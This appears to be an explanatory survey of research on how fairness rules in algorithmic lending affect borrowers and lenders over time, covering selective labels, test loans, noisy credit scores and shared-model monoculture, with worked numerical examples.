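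A rule causes active harm to a group if it lowers the group's average score. It causes relative harm if the average ends up lower than it would have under a rule that only maximised profit, even if the average rises.

Group B from the previous section has 30 people who repay with a probability of 90% and 70 who repay with a probability of 60%. The profit-maximising lender approves the 30, who gain 52.5 points each on average, so the group's average rises by 15.75. Approving ten of the others as well raises the approval-rate ratio to the four-fifths benchmark but reduces the group's average gain to 14.25 points, which is relative harm. Active harm is impossible in this group, since even lending to all 100 people would still raise the average by 5.25 points.

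A weaker group can suffer active harm. Suppose 20 of its 100 members repay with a probability of 90% and the other 80 with a probability of 50%. A borrower with a 50% chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average. The 20 safer borrowers gain 1,050 points in total, which 28 loans to the riskier members would cancel out. Any approval rate above 48% therefore lowers the group's average. If the lender approves 50% of the majority, all of whom repay with a probability of 90%, and has to match that rate in the weaker group, that group loses an average of 0.75 points per member.

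As in the previous section, the lender could instead refuse good applicants from the majority. Which option is cheaper depends on the groups' sizes. In this example, each additional risky loan costs 2 units and each good applicant turned away costs 0.4, so lending more to the weaker group is cheaper if it makes up less than a sixth of all applicants. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if approving the weaker group at the majority's usual rate would lower its average score, a rule of equal approval rates will do active harm whenever the group is a small enough share of applicants. The rule is therefore most likely to lead to risky loans for small minorities.

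Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates only among people who would repay, often requires fewer risky loans. But it can still lead to too much lending, or even reduce lending to the group it is meant to help. Suppose 30% of a disadvantaged group repay with a probability of 95% and the rest with a probability of 5%. A lender that approves only the 30% reaches 89% of the group's members who would repay. If the majority is less sharply divided, the lender may approve half of it and reach only 56% of those who would repay. One way to equalise the two figures is to turn away applicants from the disadvantaged group who are likely to repay.

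Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to see which of these cases resembles real lending. The population was 18% Black and 82% non-Hispanic white. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as profit-seeking alone. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules caused active harm. A lender facing such losses approves fewer people to begin with, so matching the white group's approval rate involves fewer risky loans.

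The paper proves that equal approval rates and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the population. The result is therefore overstated when it is summarised, as it sometimes is, as "fairness rules hurt the people they protect". The rules help more often if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group, because a profit-seeking lender then approves too few of its members and the rules lead it to approve more.

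The paper also suggests that, instead of aiming for equality, the lender choose the rule that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most for a fixed loss of profit. The lender should start with applicants just below its break-even point. In the invented example, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average and costs the lender 0.2 units, which is 150 points per unit of lost profit. An applicant with a 75% chance gains only 37.5 points per unit. US law rules out a lower threshold for one race, but the lender could lower it for everyone, at a higher cost.

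### If refusal also does harm

In the model, a refusal does the applicant no harm. Liu and colleagues defend this by noting that a declined application may lower a credit score, but only slightly compared with a default. That is reasonable for the score itself over a few weeks, but less convincing over a year or two, because someone refused a loan for a car repair may lose a job or borrow elsewhere at a far higher rate.

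Suppose a refusal costs the applicant 50 points. Approval is then better than refusal when $225p-150>-50$, which is true for any $p$ above 44%.

| Repayment probability | Average score change if approved | Approval compared with a refusal that costs 50 points | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +102.5 | +0.4 |
| 75% | +18.75 | +68.75 | −0.5 |
| 60% | −15 | +35 | −1.4 |
| 40% | −60 | −10 | −2.6 |

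If being refused also lowers an applicant's score, the applicant at 60% does better with the loan, even though the loan lowers their score on average. Under the profit-maximising rule, group B's average score falls by 19.25 points, because 70 people are refused and lose 50 points each. Approving ten more applicants reduces the fall to 15.75 points. Those ten loans are therefore a relative improvement, although they would be a relative harm if refusals left scores unchanged.

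The original paper allows for this in a footnote. Its results still hold when refusals harm applicants, as long as the profit-maximising rule does not lower the group's average. In this example the rule does lower it, so the condition fails. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a refusal harms the applicant. That harm probably differs from loan to loan, since being refused a third credit card matters much less than being refused a first mortgage.

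### Simulating many rounds

Borrowers often apply for loans again, so studying a single round of decisions is not enough. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) describe two ways to study repeated decisions, both based on a diagram of cause and effect. Researchers can simulate the process if they know how decisions change people; otherwise, they have to estimate a new rule's effects from records made under the old one. Nearly all studies of lending use simulation.

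*Fairness Is Not Static*, an influential early paper by D'Amour and colleagues (2020), extended the one-round lending model to many rounds. It used Google software that Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. In each round, a simulated bank sets thresholds, borrowers repay or default at random, and their scores change before the bank decides again. The simulations showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still fail it over the whole period.

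In an invented example, a bank approves 40% of the good borrowers in each group in a cautious year and 80% in a generous year. If group A has 100 good borrowers applying in the cautious year and 20 in the generous one, 56 of its 120 get a loan, or 47%. If group B has 20 in the cautious year and 100 in the generous one, 88 of its 120 do, or 73%. An examiner who checked each year separately would miss this gap, because the two groups' approval rates are equal within each year.

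Results from later simulations were less clear-cut. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fairness-constrained model narrowed the gap in approval rates over several lending cycles, but the weaker group's credit scores barely improved under either that model or the ordinary one. *FairSense* (2025) uses simulation for "what-if" analysis, varying many settings at once, and finds that the long-term effect of a fairness rule also depends on other parameters, including how much the bank gains and loses on each loan. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), the long-run repayment rates of two racial groups depend on how likely a decision is assumed to be to make a good borrower worse or a bad one better.

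In lending simulations, the lender usually knows how every applicant would have repaid, including those it rejected. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), the lender sees repayment only for applicants it approved, as a real lender would. In that setting, methods designed for fairness did no better for the population as a whole than a learner that ignored fairness, unless they also corrected for the missing outcomes.

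### When a fairer rule also pays the lender

Most of this work asks whether a fairness rule helps borrowers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether it might eventually help the lender too. Their lender picks its thresholds on past data by minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\,L+\lambda\,F,$$

where $L$ is the lender's loss, $F$ measures unfairness, and $\lambda$ is a fairness weight between 0 and 1. On past data, a higher weight never saves the lender money. The authors then let the decisions change people's scores, apply the same thresholds again to the changed population, and compare the results. A higher weight dominates a lower one if, in this later round, it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

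In their main experiments, $F$ is the refusal rate of the group that fares worse. They call this Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how they treat the worst-off. Refusing more people from the better-off group does not reduce $F$, so no group's approval rate falls as the weight rises.

Dominance depends on how a loan affects an applicant from the disadvantaged group who is exactly at the lender's break-even point. If, on average, that applicant would cost the lender less in the next round after a loan than after a refusal, then every fairness weight below some positive level is dominated. Ignoring fairness altogether is then a mistake even for the lender, judged by the later round.

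The invented lender illustrates why. Lending to an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying breaks even on average today. Suppose repaying raises this person's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, so that loan earns 0.4 units on average, and the lender refuses them if they default. The chance of a good second loan is then worth about 0.33 units, whereas an applicant refused today stays below the threshold and earns the lender nothing. The condition therefore holds whenever repayment makes borrowers more likely to repay next time, provided the lender counts only the profits and losses on loans it makes.

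However, dominance compares only the later round and leaves out the lender's earlier loss. Lending to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying costs the lender 0.5 units today. If repayment again raises that chance to 90%, the second loan is worth 0.3 units in expectation, which still leaves the lender 0.2 units down. To come out ahead, the lender would need to make a third loan, and the borrower would have to return instead of taking the better score to a competitor.

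Valdrighi and colleagues drew 500,000 simulated applicants from the same 2003 credit data and tried 200 fairness weights. An applicant lost 150 points for defaulting and 50 for being refused, and the researchers varied the number of points gained for repaying. The lender earned 1 unit on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default. The second and third columns of the table are calculated from the applicants' point values.

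| Points gained by repaying | Approval raises the score on average above | Approval beats refusal above | Minimum fairness weight | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | 53% | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 67% | 44% | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 50% | 33% | 0.27 | about 550 |

Without any fairness weight, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. Every weight below the minimum was dominated. The threshold for white applicants did not move. The more a repaid loan helps the borrower, the further it makes sense to lower the threshold. The weights depend on the units used for losses and refusals, so they have no meaning outside this set-up, and a bank could not adopt 0.19 as a policy.

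The advantage disappeared when $F$ was the difference between the two groups' refusal rates. The lender could then reduce unfairness by refusing more white applicants, and at a weight of about 0.4 it raised their threshold from roughly 600 to 700. White applicants were the large majority, so the business the lender lost from them outweighed its gains from Black applicants. In the later round, the lender did best with a weight of zero.

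The same paper shows that accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. In one experiment, nobody's score could rise, and a default still lowered it by 150 points. The lender treated approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid as equally bad errors. As it approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, but the lender's measured accuracy improved.

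Refusing an applicant who has a 50% chance of repaying is a mistake half the time. If the lender approves the loan, the borrower defaults, and their chance of repaying drops to 20%, then refusing them next time is a mistake only one time in five. The lender's decisions look more accurate because the borrower's prospects have become worse and easier to predict. This improvement vanished when only profits and losses on loans made were counted.

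These findings seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who used the same data and a very similar model but measured different outcomes. The 2018 paper measures borrowers' average scores after one round, assumes that refusals do no harm, and requires exactly equal approval rates. The 2026 paper measures the lender's losses and the refusal rate in the following round, and its main experiments assume that refusals do harm. Its favourable results come from a rule that does not require equality. When it used the fairness measure closest to equal approval rates, it found no gain for the lender either.

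The refusal rate also misses some of the damage that concerned the earlier authors. It counts someone who defaults on a loan and is then refused the same as someone refused from the start, although the first person's score is 100 points lower. A higher fairness weight can therefore dominate while lowering some borrowers' scores. The papers agree about applicants just below the lender's break-even point. Valdrighi and colleagues note that a small weight can extend loans to people whose scores rise on average, which with 75 points for repayment means those with a 67% to 83% chance of repaying. A strict rule of equal rates can extend loans to people well below that range.

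### Wealth, and who keeps applying

The studies of score changes assume that applicants always come back. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and replaces credit scores with wealth. Its simulator, Eutopia, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on a 1996 income dataset, and the men start out richer. Loans average about $30,000. A repaid loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth and earns the lender 18%. A default costs the lender the whole loan but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. Members of the richer group apply more often, and each approval encourages more applications from the same group for a while.

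The lender learns its rule by trial and error, aiming for profit plus a fairness term. The study compared a standard learner, which treats the population as fixed, with one that accounts for how people respond to its decisions (a case of performative prediction). The standard learner mostly ended up approving nearly everybody. The table shows the other learner's results after 3,000 rounds of 200 decision steps each, averaged over ten runs.

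| Lender's goal | Profit, relative to the profit-only rule | Final wealth gap | Growth in men's wealth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | $1.18 million | 4.7 times |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 99% | $1.09 million | 4.0 times |
| Profit and equal wealth, fixed weight | 66% | $46,500 | 1.05 times |
| Profit and equal wealth, self-adjusting weight | 17% | $71,900 | 1.06 times |

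The equal opportunity requirement hardly changed lending. The lender met it early by approving creditworthy men and women at similar rates, then lent much as it would have for profit alone. Men applied more often because they were richer, so they received four times as many loans per person as women, and the wealth gap grew. The wealth goal continued to affect lending because the gap tended to reopen.

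Under equal opportunity, women also gradually stopped applying. The share of women who got a loan each round peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the men's share rose to 12%. Equal opportunity compares only people who apply, so an auditor using it would have seen two groups treated alike. About a quarter of men and a fifth of women never received a loan. With the self-adjusting wealth goal, everyone received at least one loan, and men and women received similar numbers of loans. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, another lending simulation in which people can opt out, likewise recommends judging fairness and participation together.

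Palit and colleagues present the equal-wealth rule as keeping two-thirds of the maximum profit. That figure is correct for a version whose fairness weight they fixed in advance, at a level they had picked from training runs. With a self-adjusting weight, the equal-wealth lender kept only 17%. The 17% figure is the fairer one to compare with the equal-opportunity lender's result, because that lender also used a self-adjusting weight.

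Several features of the simulator also favour the conclusion. A loan can never make a borrower poorer, so lending more widely always looks good for borrowers. Even the riskiest applicants have a 75% chance of repaying, so the simulator leaves out the people for whom a loan is most likely to backfire. Much of the wealth gap comes from the assumption that richer groups apply more. Even when the simulated lender approved everyone, men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's.

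The outcome the lender aims for also matters. When the lender aimed to raise either total wealth or the poorer group's wealth, women's wealth grew seven to ten times as fast as men's. A US lender could not use any of these learned rules as they stand, because they take the applicant's sex as an input.

### How far to trust the simulations

The weakest part of this research is the assumed effect of a loan, because the 75 and 150 points do not come from borrowers' records. The 2003 credit data show how people with each score later paid their debts, but not how a particular loan changed their lives or scores. The data also count payment problems on any account, so the repayment probabilities are not specific to the new loan. Small changes to the assumptions can matter a great deal. Halving the reward for repayment raises the repayment probability above which a loan helps from 67% to 80%, which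 nearly eliminates the range where borrowers would gain but the lender refuses.

A credit score is also a poor measure of welfare. Two people who repay a $5,000 loan may gain the same 75 points, though one used it to train for a better job and the other went without heating to make the payments. Scores don't reflect the interest a borrower paid or what the money bought. Eutopia uses wealth instead, which is closer to what people care about, but even more of its process is invented.

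Several of the studies use the same old data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues, Valdrighi and colleagues, and *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* all start from the Federal Reserve's 2003 scores, which describe US borrowers before the 2008 financial crisis.

The general proofs still hold. One plausible population is enough to show that equal approval rates can lower a group's scores, and we don't need a simulation to see that a loan can harm someone who is unlikely to repay it. The models are also good for identifying which facts matter: how much repayment helps, how much default hurts, and how much harm a refusal does. But we can't use them to estimate how often real lenders cause these harms.

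### What happened to real marginal borrowers

Measuring how a loan affects borrowers requires comparing similar people who did and did not get one. A lender can create these groups by approving some borderline applicants at random. Researchers can also compare applicants just above a score threshold with those just below it, since the two groups are nearly identical except that most of the first group got the loan.

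In Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), a South African consumer lender approved a random selection of applicants it would normally have turned down, for loans at an annual rate of about 200%. The borrowers ended up better off than comparable applicants who were refused, on a wide range of measures that included employment, and there was some evidence that the loans were profitable. These results suggest that refusal can harm applicants and that the lender had been more cautious than was in its own interest.

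Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt found nearly the opposite in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (2019). They compared applicants on either side of the score thresholds of UK payday lenders, which offer small, very expensive short-term loans. The loans briefly eased borrowers' finances, but over the following months they caused more defaults and pushed more borrowers past their overdraft limits.

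The studies cover different countries and different loans, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest the effect of a marginal approval depends on the product and on what the applicant would have done without it. Neither gives a good estimate for an ordinary bank with a break-even point of 83%, whose borderline applicants are much safer than a payday lender's. A bank could get a first estimate by using two years of credit-bureau records to follow applicants who fell just above and just below its threshold. That would measure their later scores and missed payments, but not whether the loan had been worth having.

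## What a lender's own data cannot show

A lender has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people who received a particular decision. Liu, Raji and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have turned up for trial.

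Applications with no repayment record can far outnumber those with one. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from LendingClub, a US online lending platform, with 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%. If every application had been approved, the overall repayment rate could have been anywhere from 11%, if all the rejected applicants had defaulted, to 98%, if they had all repaid. The repayment records cannot narrow that range without further assumptions.

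### How an underestimate survives

The invented lender described earlier gains 1 unit when a loan is repaid and loses 5 when it isn't, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 83%. It has made 50 loans to people who recently became self-employed, and 39 of them repaid, so it estimates a repayment rate of 78% for the group. In the long run, 85% of such applicants would repay. Because its estimate is below the break-even rate, the lender refuses the whole group and gets no new repayments that could raise the estimate. When it refits its model a year later, it has the same 50 loans and gets 78% again.

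If a group repays 85% of its loans, a lender that estimates the repayment rate from 50 of them will, by chance, get a figure below the break-even point about one time in three.

The opposite error corrects itself. If a group that would repay 78% of its loans has unusually few defaults at first, the lender estimates its repayment rate at 85% and keeps approving its members, losing an average of 0.32 units per loan. As more defaults come in, the estimate falls and the lender stops lending to the group. Wrongly refusing the self-employed group costs only 0.1 units of lost profit per applicant, but it can go on for as long as the lender keeps its rule.

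An underestimate corrects itself if it stays above the lender's break-even point. If a group would repay 95% of its loans but the lender estimates 88%, the group still gets loans, and its repayments soon correct the estimate. Only underestimates that wrongly place a group below the break-even point persist, so the mistakes that remain after some years are mostly wrongful refusals.

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated this process, which they call censoring. One system started with data that contained no good outcomes from a group making up 15% of the population. It refitted its model in every round and never approved anyone from the group. The usual measure of accuracy is AUC, here the probability that a model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter. Platforms use the same measure to test feeds offline. On the data the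 system had collected, its AUC was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a system that started with representative data, so the measure did not reveal the problem. On the whole population, its AUC was 0.660, against 0.756 for the other system.

Permanent refusals can also begin without a skewed sample. In another simulation, a single change to the approval criteria in the first round excluded the group from every later round. Incorrect records can also cause permanent refusals. In one worked example, 70 of 100 people in a group have a good outcome, but the data list 28 of those 70 as bad. The recorded success rate is 42%, below the example's threshold of 50%, so the model rejects the whole group.

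Chien and colleagues estimate that about 26 million US consumers cannot get credit because they have no credit history, and cannot build a history without credit. Lenders are presumably right to refuse some of these people, since some would default, but a lender has no way of telling which ones.

### Estimating how refused applicants would have done

The cheapest remedy, which takes little beyond an analyst's time, is what credit analysts call reject inference. The analyst fits a model to the approved borrowers, uses it to predict how the refused applicants would have repaid, and adds those predictions to the training data. This method assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded facts repay at the same rate, which is wrong if a loan officer refused some people for a good reason that wasn't recorded. It also doesn't correct the error for the self-employed group, because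 the model would fill in each missing outcome with its own mistaken estimate of 78%.

In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova tried more careful versions of reject inference on loan applications to Australia's Commonwealth Bank. They generated artificial approvals and defaults, so they knew whether each applicant, approved or not, would have repaid. Their results, like those of Chien and colleagues, show that testing a model on approved applicants misstates its accuracy and fairness for the full population. But artificial defaults cannot show whether the assumption behind reject inference holds at a real bank.

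Sometimes a lender's records for rejected applicants and issued loans are not comparable. LendingClub's files show the amount that rejected applicants requested, but for issued loans, the credit department may have already reduced the amount shown.

Another remedy is to look up how refused applicants handled other debts. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) did this for US mortgages by checking whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next 24 months. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan. The method assumes that people who keep up with their other debts would have kept up with the mortgage. Among approved applicants, the two kinds of default were highly correlated, which supports the assumption but does not prove it for refused applicants. The lender has to pay for the records, and they leave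 out people with no other credit, who are the applicants it knows least about. The records also don't show any financial strain the new loan itself would have caused.

Where loan officers make the final decision, a lender can use differences in their strictness to estimate how often some refused applicants would have repaid, without making experimental loans. Suppose it assigns applicants to officers at random. A strict officer approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 460 repay. A lenient one approves 600 of 1,000, and 540 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, plus some others, then 80 of the 100 additional borrowers repaid. The lender can therefore estimate an 80% repayment rate for applicants whom the strict officer would refuse but the lenient one would approve.

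Estimating risk by comparing strict and lenient loan officers requires that applicants be assigned at random and that the officers differ only in strictness. It also requires many cases, because the estimate depends on a small difference between two large totals. The comparison gives no information about applicants whom every officer refuses, and a lender that hands all its decisions to one model can no longer make it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops training methods based on this idea and tests them on 10,459 approved home loan applications, with some of the outcomes artificially hidden. The method that used a range of possible risks tended to be more stable than the one that needed an exact figure.

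Blattner and Nelson applied the same logic to whole banks. US regulators periodically examine how well a bank serves its local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra loans give an idea of how borderline applicants repay. Within 24 months, 6.9% of borderline minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of other borderline borrowers, so banks seemed to stop lending at roughly the same level of risk for both groups.

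### The price of test loans

Test loans go to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse. They require the fewest assumptions, since chance alone decides who gets one, but they cost the lender money.

Suppose the invented lender makes 100 test loans to self-employed applicants. If they repay at 85%, it earns 10 units. If its old estimate of 78% was right, it loses 32. The standard error of a repayment rate $p$ measured on $n$ loans is

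$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for 85% and 100 loans is 3.6 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the measured rate will be within two standard errors of the true one.

| Test loans | Expected profit if the group repays 85% | Expected profit if it repays 78% | Range of 95% of results, if the true rate is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +10 | −32 | 78% to 92% |
| 400 | +40 | −128 | 81.5% to 88.5% |
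| 1,600 | +160 | −512 | 83.3% to 86.7% |

A hundred loans are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a repayment rate of 85% from the break-even rate of 83%. The group would look unprofitable again about one time in three. Even a typical result might not change the lender's decision. If 85 of the 100 test borrowers repay, the lender has 124 repayments from 150 loans in all, and it still refuses the group because that rate, 82.7%, is below break-even.

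Test loans can still be worthwhile, because the lender can stop after a bad first hundred and has least to gain in the cases that are hardest to settle. Lending to a group that would repay 95% of its loans earns 0.7 units per loan, and a hundred test loans would nearly always show that the group is profitable. Testing is also easier to justify when there are many applicants. If 1,000 recently self-employed people apply each year, approving them all is worth 100 units a year, so a one-off risk of 32 units looks reasonable.

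Random approval also harms some borrowers, since 15 to 22 of the hundred will probably default, which damages their credit records. Chien and colleagues warn that random approval may be unethical in lending for this reason. A lender can test only applicants just below the threshold, who default less often, but then it learns nothing about those further below it.

One online lending platform went much further and approved every application for three weeks so that researchers could see how all the applicants repaid, according to *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023). The platform's ordinary records covered 311,200 applications, of which it had approved 44%. The approved borrowers had higher incomes and more education than the rejected applicants, and 22% of them owned a home, compared with 13% of those rejected. A model trained only on the approved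 group would have learned from people who were clearly different from the rejected applicants. Few banks would risk repeating the experiment, but smaller versions exist. Stanford's business school reports Blattner as saying that some fintech companies lend to people with low scores to learn who repays.

### Thin files and noisy scores

Test loans help a lender learn how a group repays on average. They help less if the applicants' files contain too little information to distinguish between members of the group.

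Suppose a lender approves applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is above a threshold set between 80% and 85%. In one group, half the applicants would repay with a probability of 95% and half with a probability of 65%. With a precise score, the lender approves the safer half. If the score doesn't distinguish the two halves, everyone gets the average of 80%, and the lender refuses them all. This score still passes one of the standard checks, calibration, because 80% of these applicants would in fact repay. If the group's average were 85%, the same imprecision would get everyone approved. Imprecision of this kind therefore does most harm to good borrowers in groups whose average is below the threshold.

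Blattner and Nelson measured the noise in VantageScore 3.0. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised consumers from 2009 to 2017 with data on property, income and estimated ethnicity. Among mortgage applicants, the score's AUC was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

To test whether the model or the credit files caused the gap in accuracy between groups, the researchers built their own models from 219 credit-report variables and about 365,000 applicants. Fitting a separate model for each group barely changed the gap, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in training, so the files were the more likely cause. The credit score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences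 in the length, variety and default history of the files explained roughly half of the gap. Much of the rest was among people with no past defaults. Adding records of payday loans, which the main credit agencies often lack, did not reduce the gap.

They then used an economic model of the mortgage market to estimate the effect of the noise. In that model, about 35% of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with more than half of other applicants. Making the scores equally precise raised minority approvals by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Approvals for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also revealed loans that lenders should not have made. According to the paper's abstract, equal precision would halve the disparities for disadvantaged groups in general, but for approval rates that holds only for minorities. The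 figures also depend on simplifying assumptions, such as perfect competition between lenders, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than the finding that noise matters.

The noise can sustain itself. People who get fewer loans have thinner files, which makes their next scores less precise.

A more flexible model can make better use of a lender's data, but it cannot supply facts missing from that data. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default on US mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the machine-learning models. In the paper's simulated credit market, machine learning also widened differences in interest rates, both between and within groups.

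A flexible model might do this by inferring race from the other inputs, or by fitting more complicated relationships between those inputs and default. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the better fit. Suppose an old model gives 100 applicants an 84% chance of repaying, and a new one gives 60 of them a 90% chance and the other 40 a 75% chance. Both models are right on average. But if the lender requires at least 80%, the 40 lose their loans although nothing about them has changed, and a group with more members among the 40 loses more loans. Banning race as an input would not prevent this.

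### When lenders share a model

A wrongful refusal does less damage if the applicant can simply go to another lender. Suppose there are five lenders and each refuses 20% of applicants. If their refusals are independent of one another, the share that all five refuse is

$$0.2^5=0.00032,$$

or 0.032%, which is 32 people in 100,000. If all five use the same model and the same threshold, they refuse the same 20,000. Partial sharing has most of the same effect. If every lender refuses the same 10% of applicants and picks its other refusals independently, just over 10% of applicants can't borrow anywhere.

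Good lenders ought to agree about applicants who really are unlikely to repay, so complete independence is not a sensible goal. The danger is that lenders will share mistakes. If each of the five lenders had its own 50 early loans to self-employed people, each would have a one-in-three chance of wrongly refusing the group, but the chance of all five doing so would be only 0.4%. If they all bought one model fitted to the same 50 loans, the chance of all five wrongly refusing the group would be one in three.

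*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which Hedden and Raghavan discuss in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), offers an explanation of why lenders might choose the same model even if the result is worse. In its model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a shared ranking that is somewhat more accurate. The shared ranking can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even when the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own rankings. If the shared ranking wrongly puts an excellent candidate near the bottom, both firms miss that person, whereas with independent rankings one firm might still have hired them. The losses in this model are modest and occur only under particular conditions.

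*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani, Creel and others, tested the theory on standard fairness datasets. Models that shared training data gave more uniform outcomes, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups.

The best evidence from real decisions is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. On average, the company's models recommended against 42% of the applicants for a position. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four, and among people who applied to ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. If rejections were independent and occurred at the average rate, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%.

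The excess could arise without shared mistakes, because some applicants may be weaker candidates for almost any job, and employers deciding separately would also reject them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues answer with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and found repeated rejections no more common than chance would predict. But the researchers had made the applications about equally attractive, so there were few weak candidates for the firms to agree on. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that the measured excess can almost disappear if the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence.

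When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of pymetrics' hiring models, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent, and few people would submit 25 mortgage applications.

Language models could make lenders' decisions more alike even if the lenders buy from different companies. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases in these models exclude some groups from hiring more often than others.

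Research on credit itself has only begun. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) studies the question in a simulated market, drawing on earlier findings that a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question can change with the order of the options. If many lenders ask the same model to choose between "approve" and "refuse" in the same format, they could share an error that has nothing to do with the applicant. How often this happens at real lenders is unknown.

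### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics have exaggerated, though Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that the critics often cite. They argue that a shared hiring model does not increase the number of people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same. If the first firm takes the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. They expect lending to work similarly, since lenders have a set amount of money to lend.

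The argument is weaker for loans. A lender with a break-even point of 83% stops there even if it has money left, and if five such lenders share a score, they all stop at the same person. Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed thresholds would let more people succeed under separate models, but they object that this amounts to assuming more jobs. In credit, the equivalent assumption of more loans is fairly natural, because a lender that finds more borrowers who would be profitable can often raise more money.

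Their argument about accuracy is stronger. Suppose five separate models each independently refuse 10% of good applicants, and a better shared model refuses only 4%. A good applicant who applies to one lender should prefer the shared model. One who applies to two lenders has a 1% chance of being refused by both under separate models, compared with 4% under the shared one. Separate models therefore favour people who apply to several lenders, and Hedden and Raghavan note that in job markets people who apply more widely tend to be wealthier.

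Shopping around also helps people get loans they are likely to default on. If five lenders use separate models and each model wrongly approves 20% of these applicants, 67% of those who try all five lenders will get a loan from at least one.

A shared model can also draw on more evidence. If the five lenders pooled their early loans, they would have 250 records of self-employed borrowers instead of 50 each, and the chance of wrongly refusing the group would fall from a third to about a quarter. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, firms chose better candidates when they used a single ranking that averaged their information than when each relied on its own. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is always practical, since somebody has to collect all the firms' information.

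They are most persuaded by the objection that a shared model may stop trying uncertain options. They simulated people who choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares one record, an unlucky start can turn the whole population away from the better option. Groups that kept separate records identified the better option more often. This is the selective-labels problem across a whole market, and test loans are a remedy here too. A shared model that regularly approves some uncertain applicants could learn faster than any single lender.

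### How applicants respond to a known rule

When applicants change their behavior because of what they know about a lender's rule, the change is improvement if it makes them more likely to repay, and gaming if it raises only their predicted chance of repaying.

Paying off a credit card before applying for a loan can make someone better able to repay, or it can only make their application look better. Someone who pays off the card and keeps the balance low has more money left each month for a new loan. Someone else borrows from a cousin to clear the card a week before applying and runs the balance up again afterwards. Their files look the same on the day they apply, and the lender finds out the difference only if it makes the loans.

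Gaming can harm honest applicants. Suppose 100 people have a predicted repayment probability of 84%, just above the break-even point. The prediction is right for 70 of them, but the other 30 have a true probability of 80% and raised their prediction by gaming. The group's true average is 82.8%, which is below break-even, so the lender refuses all 100 once it notices. The honest 70 can then give up or start gaming too.

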